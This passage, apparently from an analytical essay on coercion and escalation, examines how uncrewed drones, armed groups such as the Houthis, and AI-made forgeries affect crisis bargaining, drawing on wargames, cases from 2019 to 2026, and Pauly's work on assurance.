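The island crisis illustrates the first advantage. If warships cost 1 a month, a half-hearted challenger can stay for two months. If uncrewed boats cost 0.1 a month, it can stay for twenty, and a defender hoping to outlast it may have to wait that long.

The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different threats. Cheap drones make the coercer's threat to keep sending drones credible, but not a threat to do anything worse. Their leverage therefore depends on how much harm the drones can do, which may be considerable, as Ukraine's June 2025 strike on Russian bombers showed. It also depends on how hard it is for the target to hold out. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes Zegart's argument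 as applying to states that have armed drones and face opponents without them. If the defender can supply its garrison with cheap drones of its own, it can wait for twenty months too.

Assurance is a separate problem. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto found that drones used against terrorist groups were very good at imposing costs but poor at conveying clear threats and promises of restraint, according to the Atlantic Council's summary of their research, *Grieco in International Politics* (2021).

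### What officers did after losing an aircraft

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, designed a crisis scenario and varied only the type of aircraft.

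The 28 players, all with military experience, formed seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over the territory of a US ally. Four randomly chosen teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had thirty minutes to recommend a response.

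| Aircraft lost | Teams | Recommended military strikes | Planned a military recovery of wreckage or bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator drone | 4 | 0 | 1, "if easy" |
| Crewed MC-12, four dead | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would invite further attacks. The teams that lost a crew sounded angrier and accepted more risk, but still chose targets they hoped would limit Katunian casualties.

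Only seven teams took part, but all three that lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They too favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone. The difference remained even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived, so deaths don't fully explain it.

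Removing the crew therefore seems to reduce the second of Pauly and McDermott's two probabilities, the chance that a leader reacts to an incident by escalating. But Lin-Greenberg's players were planners, not elected leaders, and they faced one loss in one crisis, with no opponent responding to their moves. Lin-Greenberg expects states to lose patience if repeated losses start to limit what their militaries can do. The lost drone was also unarmed, and the experiment did not test how a state might react to a drone attack.

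### More incidents, each less dangerous

If shooting down a drone is unlikely to start a war, states will probably do it more often. Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts this in *The Remote Revolution*. In a critical note on the book, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University summarizes its thesis as "more but milder conflicts". Alnajar also cites one of the book's surveys, in which officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed aircraft than an equally threatening crewed one.

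Alnajar's main criticism is that Lin-Greenberg studies one incident at a time and never works out whether the overall effect is more violence or less. The answer depends on how often shootdowns happen and how likely each one is to start a wider fight. Suppose two states that use crewed aircraft have two shootdowns a year, each with a 5% chance of starting a wider fight. The yearly risk is just under 10%. If they switch to drones and have ten shootdowns a year, each with a 1% chance, the risk is about the same. If each has a 2% chance, the risk rises to about 18%. Nobody has good estimates of either figure for any real pair of rivals.

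The challenger's restraint after a loss also helps the defender. If the defender knows that the challenger won't retaliate for a sunken boat, it can sink the boats one by one until the supply route is clear. The challenger could prevent this by programming the boats to return fire, as in the original example, but that puts the defender's sailors at risk and brings back the danger of machines reacting to each other. It could also place a crewed ship among the boats. Either option gives up some of the safety that made uncrewed boats attractive.

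### Is there a ceiling on escalation?

Drones fit the stability–instability paradox well because they give states many more ways to fight without either side fearing nuclear war. Scholars usually trace the paradox to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder's work in the 1960s. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's book, which describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder".

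James Johnson argues that the risk of nuclear war cannot be relied on to keep such fighting limited. He says the usual version of the stability-instability paradox assumes that leaders can see the line between conventional and nuclear war and will stop before crossing it. He thinks low-level aggression between nuclear-armed states makes unintended nuclear use more likely, especially once AI is involved in the fighting. He supports this with fictional scenarios of future wars, which show how a limited clash might get out of control but not how likely that is.

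The disagreement matters to a coercer because the stability-instability paradox assumes a firm limit on escalation, while brinkmanship depends on the risk of nuclear war. If the limit is firm, the defender has no reason to fear that the uncrewed boats will lead to nuclear war, and the only pressure on it comes from the harm they do. If the limit is weak, the boats create the shared risk that Schelling described, which also endangers the challenger. If the challenger sends boats because it thinks the limit is firm, and the defender thinks the same, the boats create no nuclear leverage, even if both sides are wrong.

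### Small steps and doubtful responsibility

Drones are useful for probing, which means taking a step too small to justify a serious response, watching what happens, and then taking another. Schelling called this "salami tactics". Suppose the defender would fight to prevent a loss of 5 but not a loss of 0.5. If uncrewed boats restrict its supply route a little more each week, adding a loss of 0.5 each time, the defender will have lost 5 after ten weeks without facing a single step it would fight to prevent.

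By probing, the challenger also learns how quickly the defender detects an intruder, who has authority to fire and which allies object. Each test with crewed ships would put sailors at risk, so the challenger can run many more tests with drones.

The defender can answer with equally small steps, for instance by sinking any boat that crosses a published line. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest this is safer against uncrewed boats than crewed ones. It may still be expensive if each shot costs more than the boat it destroys, and it may be less effective if the defender can't find all the boats.

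Uncertainty over who is responsible helps the coercer by making retaliation harder to justify. Even when it is clear which country built a drone, it may not be clear whether anyone meant to send it across the border. Jamming or a navigation fault can send a drone along the same path as a deliberate order would. An alliance whose members disagree about intent may spend days discussing the evidence.

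But a target can obey a demand only if it knows who is making it and what would count as compliance. If the defender thinks many of the drones it sees have gone astray, and that more will stray whatever it concedes, giving up the island would reduce the danger too little to be worthwhile, as with the destroyed satellite.

A coercer can try to avoid this problem by denying responsibility in public and admitting it in private, as Chinese officials seem to have done over Volt Typhoon. That protects it from public demands for retaliation, but the target must then believe a private messenger whose government says the opposite. Denial is much better suited to probing, annoying or wearing down an opponent than to compellence.

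### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement the year before and was using sanctions to demand stricter limits on Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and its support for armed groups. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted. It said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards called the shootdown a clear message about Iran's borders.

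Iran had tested American reactions before it shot down an American drone in 2019. In 2012 it reportedly fired at a Predator over the Gulf. Lin-Greenberg told Air Force Times that the United States responded with "nasty diplomatic notes" and fighter escorts (*Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more*, 2019). After the 2019 shootdown, an Iranian commander said that a crewed American plane with 35 people aboard had been nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it.

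President Trump said that having nobody in the drone made "a big, big difference". He then said that he had called off strikes that might have killed 150 people, because they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

Neither government gave the other what it wanted. The United States imposed more sanctions within days, and Iran did not accept the American demands. A month later, the United States said one of its warships had brought down an Iranian drone, which Iran denied.

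The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) concludes that Iran's shootdown of an American aircraft didn't start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, but he also cited the Iranian deaths expected from a retaliatory strike, and a president reluctant to start a war might have held back even if the aircraft had carried a crew. The shootdown may have made American commanders more careful about where they flew, but no public concession shows that it did. The case is much better evidence that removing the crew limits retaliation than that attacking drones works as coercion.

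### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India, which had long demanded that Pakistan stop supporting militants, blamed Pakistan for the attack. Pakistan denied involvement. India then suspended a treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus river system, and on 7 May it attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian jets.

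Over the next two days, both countries sent drones across the border in larger numbers than any two nuclear-armed states had used against each other before. Indian officials said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in one night, at 36 locations, possibly to test air defences and gather intelligence. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, and India said it had disabled an air-defence system at Lahore. On 10 May each side attacked the other's air bases, and that afternoon they agreed to stop firing.

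The ceasefire was the only clear concession, and both countries made it. Pakistan did not publicly accept India's demand about militants, and India left the water treaty suspended.

The drones' effect on the conflict can only be inferred. They may have limited the violence by letting each government respond without risking more pilots after the first night's air battle. They may also have prolonged it by giving both sides another way to retaliate and by exposing the air defences that later missiles had to get past. Neither side seems to have treated the loss of its own drones as a reason to escalate, as Lin-Greenberg would expect, but the drones that got through were themselves attacks.

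It is even harder to credit the drones with the ceasefire. By then the two countries had hit each other's air bases, American officials were calling both governments, and there were reports, which Pakistan's defence minister denied, that the body overseeing Pakistan's nuclear weapons was about to meet. Any of these could have influenced leaders more than the drones did. The fighting also fits both views of the nuclear ceiling. It stopped well below nuclear use, as Snyder's followers would predict, but it had grown every day until then.

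### NATO airspace since September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member may do if it feels threatened. NATO then started an operation called Eastern Sentry to strengthen its eastern air defences. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly disagreed.

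Later that month, three Russian fighter jets spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. The alliance was more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft, which matches Lin-Greenberg's survey.

NATO forces shot down more drones in 2026. A French jet destroyed one over Latvia in June, as Sytas and Laizans reported in *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (2026). In September, NATO jets shot down another over Lithuania after about thirty minutes there. Lithuanian officials said it had probably come from Belarus and was probably carrying explosives, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026). None of these shootdowns led to open fighting between Russia and NATO.

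The most serious incident occurred on 20 November 2026, when three objects crossed into Poland. Polish authorities at first thought they were probably two missiles and a drone, but prosecutors later identified all three as Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles. They landed about 35 kilometres from an exercise by European troops preparing for a possible post-war mission in Ukraine. Tusk said the incident was probably an intentional provocation, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026).

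If Russia was trying to coerce NATO, its demand isn't clear. In talks on ending the war in Ukraine, it has demanded that NATO forces leave the Baltic states, and it has reportedly demanded that Finland leave the alliance. Daily Baltic's *Madise urges Russia's neighbours to consider border sanctions* (2026) reported that Estonia's president, Ülle Madise, called the first demand absurd. A government that denies sending drones on purpose can't openly offer to stop them in return for either concession. Other possible aims, such as frightening Europeans out of arming Ukraine or sending troops there, are guesses based on when and where the drones flew.

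NATO has not withdrawn its forces from the Baltic states. According to NPR's *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026), its leaders have promised to increase support for Ukraine in response to strikes near alliance territory. That is the opposite of what Russia would want from a campaign to reduce that support.

Russia may have had more success discouraging NATO from doing something new. After the missiles landed, Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down threatening missiles and drones while they were over Ukraine. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said there was no consensus. At a meeting on 2 December, the United States warned against letting the war spread, according to PBS News' *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026). Jutarnji list reported in *Propala šansa da NATO postigne prijelomni dogovor* (2026) that the allies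 were too divided to issue even a joint statement.

Fear of escalation probably influenced that outcome, but it isn't clear that the incursions caused the fear. Russia's nuclear arsenal would make some governments cautious about firing into Ukrainian airspace even without any drone incursions. NATO also works by unanimity, so a few reluctant members can block a proposal that most support. Even Poland's foreign minister was wary of the damage that shootdowns might cause. The missiles also revived the Polish proposal, which Russia is very unlikely to have wanted.

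Estonia provides a useful comparison because Russia openly threatened it over a specific act, so Estonia knew who was threatening it and what Russia wanted. The Estonian government decided to close its road crossings with Russia after an arson attack on a drone manufacturer, which it blamed on Russian military intelligence. Moscow warned that Estonia was bringing the situation to the brink of open war, but Estonia closed the crossings anyway on 30 November. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in WKJC's *US and NATO need to 'push' Putin* that Putin was "playing with the fear of escalation" and would continue if Estonia didn't respond.

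## What armed groups and other third parties can do

If a crisis with NATO escalated out of control, Russia could lose ports, factories and cities. An armed group may have much less to lose. In the island example, the challenger values its losses in a nuclear war at 1,000 and will accept a risk of about 2% to win a prize worth 20. A group that wanted the island just as much, but expected to lose only 100 in a war, would accept a risk of about 17%.

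Few groups can create a risk of nuclear war on their own. A group can do limited harm and demand something for itself, which is direct coercion, or it can try to draw two states into a conflict with each other, which is catalytic escalation. Direct coercion requires the group to make itself and its demand known, but a group attempting catalytic escalation usually has to hide, because two states are unlikely to fight if they know that someone else provoked them.

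### Bargaining without a state

Retaliation works poorly against fighters who can scatter and hide. A group that governs territory is easier to hurt, because it has airports and harbours to lose and a population that expects it to pay salaries.

The target may also find it harder to give in. A government that bargains with an armed group treats it as a legitimate power, which can be more humiliating than conceding to another state. The group's promise to stop is also hard to trust, since its leaders may not control all their fighters.

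Many armed groups have a patron, a state that supplies money, weapons or intelligence. If the patron openly shares the risk, the group's threats become more serious because the target has to worry about a wider war, but the target can also retaliate against the patron. If the patron disowns the group, it may escape retaliation, but it can't offer to call off the attacks. In March 2025, President Trump said he would treat every shot by the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement, as a shot by Iran. Iran replied that the Houthis made their own decisions.

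A patron can benefit from pressure it doesn't admit to directing. According to The Washington Institute's *Yemen's Truce at Risk*, funeral events in Iran gave the Houthis an opportunity to press Saudi Arabia, and gave Tehran an opportunity to signal that it had leverage at a maritime chokepoint other than the Strait of Hormuz.

### The Houthi campaign against shipping

The Houthis control much of Yemen (CBS News, *Who are the Houthi rebels?*), so they can threaten ships passing through the Bab el-Mandeb strait on their way to the Suez Canal. In November 2023, they announced that they would attack Israeli ships in response to Israel's attacks in Gaza. They demanded that Israel end its offensive and let in aid. They soon began attacking ships with no obvious link to Israel.

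Houthi fighters captured one ship, the *Galaxy Leader*, by landing on it from a helicopter. After that, they relied mostly on missiles, drones and uncrewed boats carrying explosives. By the end of 2025, they had attacked more than a hundred merchant ships and sunk four.

MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) gives figures for the effect on container shipping. Capacity is in TEU, where one TEU is equivalent to one twenty-foot container.

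| Period | Average weekly container ship capacity through the Suez Canal |
|---|---|
| 2023, before the last week | 1,290,000 TEU |
| Last week of 2023 | 330,000 TEU |
| February 2024 to mid-2026 | 141,000 TEU |
| First two weeks of October 2026 | 753,000 TEU |

Most of this fall came from the shipping companies' own caution. A hundred attacks in two years is few for a route that tens of thousands of ships used to take, but owners couldn't tell which ship would be next, and they could sail round Africa instead. The shipping association BIMCO estimates that the detours raised global demand for container ships by about 10%. Egypt, which lost canal fees, and European and Asian companies bore much of the cost, though none of them could grant the Houthis' demand.

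The United States organised a naval force to protect shipping in December 2023, and began bombing Houthi targets with Britain the next month. The European Union sent its own naval mission, but none of this brought the container lines back. Trump then ordered a much heavier bombing campaign, which lasted from 15 March to 6 May 2025 and killed more than 200 civilians, according to *Trump's Comments on Yemen War Suggest US-Ansar Allah Ceasefire Still in Effect* (DeCamp, 2026).

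Oman mediated a ceasefire that ended the campaign. The Lowy Institute's *An America-First approach in Yemen* points out that the Houthis had suffered only limited military damage, although Trump said they had "capitulated", and that they could go on fighting Israel, which the agreement left out. Each side had deterred the other from continuing the fight, but neither had achieved what it first wanted. The Houthis sank two more merchant ships that July, neither of them American.

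The Houthi campaign did not make Israel stop the war in Gaza. The Houthis paused their attacks on Red Sea shipping after the ceasefires of January and October 2025, but those ceasefires followed long hostage negotiations and heavy American pressure. No public evidence shows that the attacks made much difference.

### Saudi Arabia's turn

The next round began on 13 July 2026, when Yemen's internationally recognised government said it had bombed the runway at Sanaa, the Houthi-held capital, to stop an Iranian aircraft from landing. The Houthis blamed Saudi Arabia. On 20 July, they banned Saudi-linked ships from the Red Sea in what they called a "blockade-for-blockade", according to Xinhua's *What's driving Houthi escalation against Saudi Arabia?* (2026). Saudi Arabia denies besieging Yemen.

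This time the target could grant the demand, and it was unusually vulnerable. The war between the United States and Iran had disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, so Saudi Arabia was sending much of its oil by pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea. Shipments of Yanbu crude through the Bab el-Mandeb fell from about 3 million barrels a day to 1.5 million, according to figures from the data firm Kpler cited by Xinhua.

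In September, the Houthis made their biggest land grab in years, according to NPR's *What to know after a week of Houthi attacks that threaten Saudi oil* (2026). MarineLink's *Houthis Launch New Attack Against Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that they captured Perim Island at the mouth of the Red Sea and fired dozens of missiles and drones at a Saudi airbase. Riyadh blamed Iran-backed fighters in Iraq for a separate attack that knocked out the pipeline to Yanbu, according to the same article.

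The Houthis also seem to have kept the United States, Saudi Arabia's most powerful friend, out of the fighting. According to Ynet's *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026), they reportedly met American officials in Oman and promised to respect the 2025 ceasefire and spare American ships, but reserved the right to attack Saudi ones. Euronews' *Houthis pledge not to target US ships after Trump scraps Yemen strikes* (2026) adds that American media reported Trump had called off planned strikes at the last minute. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *沙特船只照打不误，美胡谅解协议只为保护美国商船* (2026), Houthi leaders publicly dismissed talk of an understanding as fantasy, though most of the analysts it quotes think one exists.

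Trump had other reasons to stay out, including the war with Iran. But the Houthis' offer was easy for him to accept, because he was already not bombing them and only had to continue.

The Houthis have not yet won a comparable concession from Saudi Arabia. By mid-November, fighting near the strait continued without major advances or retreats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (2026). On 29 November, the Saudi-led coalition said it would keep up its military pressure until the Houthis negotiated (Arab News, *Yemen war can end 'tomorrow' if Houthis sit at negotiation table*, 2026).

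The next day, the Houthis announced a seven-point proposal, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. The proposal would reopen ports and airports, end blockades, allow unrestricted oil exports and use oil revenue to pay public salaries across Yemen. A party that broke any part of the agreement would be responsible for breaching all of it. Riyadh had not replied at the time of the announcement.

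Container lines kept returning to the Suez Canal. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced the first return of this wave two weeks before the ban on Saudi ships and added three more services in mid-November (Schuler, 2026, *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services*). Most container traffic had stayed away for more than a year after the 2025 ceasefire, but the companies now seem to believe that the Houthis will keep to Saudi targets. In early October, container capacity through the Bab el-Mandeb was still 48% below its August 2023 level, according to Ship & Bunker's *Red Sea Container Shipping Return Gains Pace as Capacity Doubles* (2026).

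The companies may also be too confident. In August, an attack killed four crew members on the *Tihamah*, a small Egyptian-owned cargo ship. Yemen's government blamed the Houthis, who had not claimed responsibility when MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) appeared.

### How much of the campaign was automated

Very little of the Houthis' success depended on AI, as far as anyone has shown publicly. People chose which ships to attack, set the routes that the long-range drones mostly followed, and could steer the explosive boats remotely. Some of the missiles could home in on a ship during their final approach, but navies have had missiles like that for decades.

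The clearest examples of automation in the Houthi campaign were on the American side. In January 2024, an American destroyer shot down a Houthi missile with a Phalanx gun, which can detect and fire at incoming weapons automatically. US Central Command also said that AI had helped it find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. The campaign is therefore good evidence of what an armed group can do with cheap uncrewed weapons and missiles, but it provides little evidence of what the group could do with autonomous ones.

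It isn't a clear case of brinkmanship either. Shipowners stayed away because a missile might hit their ship, and would have stayed away even with no chance of a wider war. The danger of a wider war probably matters more to Saudi Arabia and the United States, but it is hard to separate from the damage to oil exports.

### Setting two states against each other

A third party that wants the challenger and the defender to fight over the island needs each government to blame the other and respond with force before finding out what happened. It doesn't need a credible threat or a promise to stop, because it isn't asking for anything.

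An ordinary terrorist attack may be the most effective provocation. India mobilised its army after the 2001 attack on its parliament and bombed Pakistan after the 2025 attack in Kashmir. But nobody has established that the gunmen in either case wanted a war between the two countries. It is also unclear whether India was deceived, since it blamed Pakistan for supporting such groups.

Forgeries and false signals have a weaker record. Some of the best-documented cases are these:

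- In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and an Israeli hacker.
- In November 2008, during the Mumbai terrorist attacks, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, contacted the real minister, who said he had made no such call.
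- In May 2017, hackers published invented remarks by Qatar's ruler on the website of its state news agency. Qatar quickly said they were false, but Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states cut relations with it two weeks later.
- In June 2021, false tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching a Russian naval base in Crimea. Webcam footage showed both of them in port at Odesa.

None of these incidents started a war. The 2008 call came closest to catalytic escalation, but one conversation exposed it. Exposing the Qatar forgery didn't help, because Qatar's neighbours had quarrelled with it for years and had little interest in being corrected. American officials later told reporters that the United Arab Emirates, one of the four states, had arranged the hack, which it denied. A forgery may therefore be more useful as a pretext for a government that already wants a confrontation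 than as a way to trick a reluctant one.

AI makes convincing forgeries much easier to make. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that small groups have already made convincing deepfakes, and lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. It spread widely, but there is no public sign that either government acted on it.

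A government that receives an alarming video can compare it with other evidence. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 2% chance that the challenger has ordered an attack. A leaked video then shows the challenger's commander giving the order. The defender thinks such a video would appear half the time if the order were real and 5% of the time if it were not, so its estimate should rise to about 17%. Its satellites then show no preparations. If they would show none 10% of the time when an attack had been ordered and 95% of the time when it had not, the estimate should fall back to about 2%.

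In a tense crisis, where the defender starts at 30%, the same video would raise its estimate to about 81%, and the satellite check would bring it back to 31%. The forger therefore has the best chance in a crisis that is already dangerous, when the defender has no time to check. The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which they would not be if the forger had also tampered with the satellite data.

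Even if a government believes a forgery, it has reasons to wait. If it has a second-strike capability, it can usually take the time to call its opponent before doing anything irreversible. The more worrying scenarios are those without this pause, for instance if a third party feeds false data to weapons that fire automatically. No such case is known. Governments that grow used to forgeries may also ignore a genuine warning.

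### Could a small war start a large one?

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether wars involving smaller states and armed groups make war between great powers more likely. Its main model multiplies four factors: the rate of smaller wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share in which de-escalation fails.

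The paper doesn't put numbers on these factors, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose ten smaller wars begin each year, great powers take opposing sides in 20% of them, 10% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and de-escalation then fails 5% of the time. That gives 0.01 great-power wars a year, or one a century. If de-escalation failed 10% of the time instead, the rate would double, even though de-escalation would still succeed nine times out of ten.

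A second model covers indirect effects, such as smaller states changing patrons, disinformation damaging trust, and armies testing AI weapons in other people's wars. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises, and the chance that a crisis becomes a war, by a factor representing the instability that smaller wars cause.

Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make it easier to deny supporting a proxy, so great powers will probably become involved in proxy conflicts more often. They also expect faster decisions and autonomous weapons to increase the pressure to escalate. But deniability can also limit a conflict. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous when it invaded openly in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy conflicts will raise the risk of great-power war, but acknowledge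 that the increase may be small.

These judgements rest on published research, historical cases and the researchers' own estimates. Kempkey and colleagues say their probability terms describe whether a factor will rise, not by how much. They take those terms from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, but "somewhat likely" isn't on it.

The historical evidence is ambiguous. The paper counts dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts and no direct war between the superpowers. It argues that this reflects successful crisis management more than low risk, and cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. The false alarms show that the systems often made mistakes, but not that any mistake nearly caused a war. The count of zero direct wars also depends on leaving out Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought each other for more than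 two years.

The paper is less reliable on India and Pakistan, which it says now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. In their 1971 war, the Soviet Union supported India, while the United States and China supported Pakistan.

Saudi Arabia's war with the Houthis shows how hard the factors would be to measure. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman reportedly asked Trump for military help twice in September 2026 and received intelligence and targeting data, but no American strikes. A researcher could count that as great-power involvement or as successful restraint. The United States might have launched strikes if the Houthis had hit an American ship, or if it hadn't already been fighting Iran.

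## Turning danger into concessions at the negotiating table

By publishing their seven points in November 2026, the Houthis at least told Saudi Arabia what would end the fighting. Many coercers put more work into the threat than into offering the target a way out. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that this is a common reason threats fail. The book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, reports that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as promises of restraint.

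### What a frightened target needs

A target that wants to give in needs a demand it can meet, time to meet it, and some reason to believe the danger will end once it complies.

In 1941 the United States was restricting Japan's oil supply, about 80% of which was American. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes how Japan offered concessions in late August and President Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. In November, when Japan was ready to accept a deal, he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government.

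The same chapter describes how a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam in 1940 unless it surrendered. The city surrendered, but the order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. A deadline therefore has to leave time for news of a surrender to reach the coercer's own forces.

In the island crisis, the deadline has another complication, because the danger grows by about 0.1% a day while everyone waits. Suppose it takes ten days to evacuate the garrison, and the boats stay close until the last soldier has gone. A defender that agreed on the first day would run a 1% risk of nuclear war and lose the island, an average result of −10. If it instead held out for the fifteen days the challenger plans to stay, its average result would be −5.15. The challenger has to pull the boats back when the evacuation begins, or the defender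 does better by refusing. But once the boats have pulled back, the defender can load its ships very slowly. (Deadlines also affect how some language models play simulated crises.)

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 failed largely because victims had little reason to believe that paying would get their files back. Hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Nobody could doubt the threat, because the damage was already done, but a week later only about 300 victims had paid. Some of the others presumably had backups or didn't know how to pay, so distrust of the hackers can't explain every refusal.

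### The assurance dilemma

A coercer can't always fix this by adding a promise. Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable can make its promise of restraint less believable. An army massed on the border shows that an attack is possible, but it will be just as able to attack after the target has complied. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that whether a target believes such promises depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Doubts about these promises may help explain why American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, by different estimates.

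Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it concedes. The coercer may have attached several demands to one penalty. South Africa's government saw little point in giving up its nuclear programme in the 1980s when sanctions over apartheid would continue. The coercer may also have partners that want more than it does. Or the concession may reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or greedier. Saddam Hussein tended to admit only what he thought inspectors already knew about Iraq's weapons programmes, and eventually told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

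A coercer can address these fears by attaching a separate penalty to each demand, controlling its partners, and showing the target how much it already knows. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, American and British officials shared intelligence with the Libyans about the smuggling network that had supplied them. Before the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from sanctions over missiles and foreign policy.

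The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Pauly had archives and recordings that show what some targets were thinking, which is rare in this field. But Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, even though nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was partial and that the programme moved underground. Still, a severe enough threat can apparently win some concessions without a promise. The cases also involve coercers much stronger than their targets. Promises may be easier to believe in the island crisis, where each side has nuclear weapons and could punish the other for cheating.

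The coercers Pauly describes mostly lose control of people. Coercers who use unpredictable boats or automated launch systems can also lose control of equipment, and they can't promise to remove a risk they don't control. Hackers could reassure a target by showing how much they already know, but that might help the target find them and shut them out.

### A fleet that can be recalled and one that can't

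Suppose the challenger can send either the sixty boats or sixty small uncrewed submarines. The boats broadcast their positions, and the challenger has shown foreign observers that they turn back when recalled. The submarines operate without radio contact for three months, so nobody can recall them, and they attack anything that sounds like one of the defender's ships.

As before, the defender values the island at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The challenger pulls the boats back when the evacuation starts, which takes two days. The submarines keep hunting the defender's ships elsewhere after the garrison has gone.

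| | Boats | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk of war if the garrison stays | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Total risk of war if it leaves | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Defender's average result from staying | −5.15 | −8.18 |
| Defender's average result from leaving | −2 | −14 |

The defender should give way to the boats and defy the submarines, even though the submarines are more dangerous. As with the destroyed satellite, the choice depends on how much giving way lowers the risk. Giving way lowers it by 1.3 percentage points for the boats but only 0.4 for the submarines, and keeping the island is worth about one percentage point of risk to the defender.

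A recall signal restores the challenger's promise but weakens its threat, because the defender can wait for the challenger to lose its nerve and call the submarines home. Five days of waiting would add a 0.5% risk of war, an expected loss of about 5 for the defender. If the defender plans to leave after that unless the submarines have gone, waiting is better than leaving at once only if it puts the chance of an early recall above about 42%. A challenger with a reputation for bluffing may therefore find that the signal weakens its threat too much. Removing the signal wouldn't solve that challenger's problem, though. The defender would stop waiting for a recall, but it would also have no reason to leave, since leaving wouldn't bring the submarines home.

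Schelling's roulette box avoided the trade-off because only the adversary could stop the wheel, by complying. Pauly describes the ideal as a threat that "loses its teeth upon the target's compliance", for instance because retreat takes the target out of range. Some real threats come close to this. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send refugees by bus into the European Union unless it received more aid. Once the aid was paying to house the refugees in Turkey, the government had less reason to send them away.

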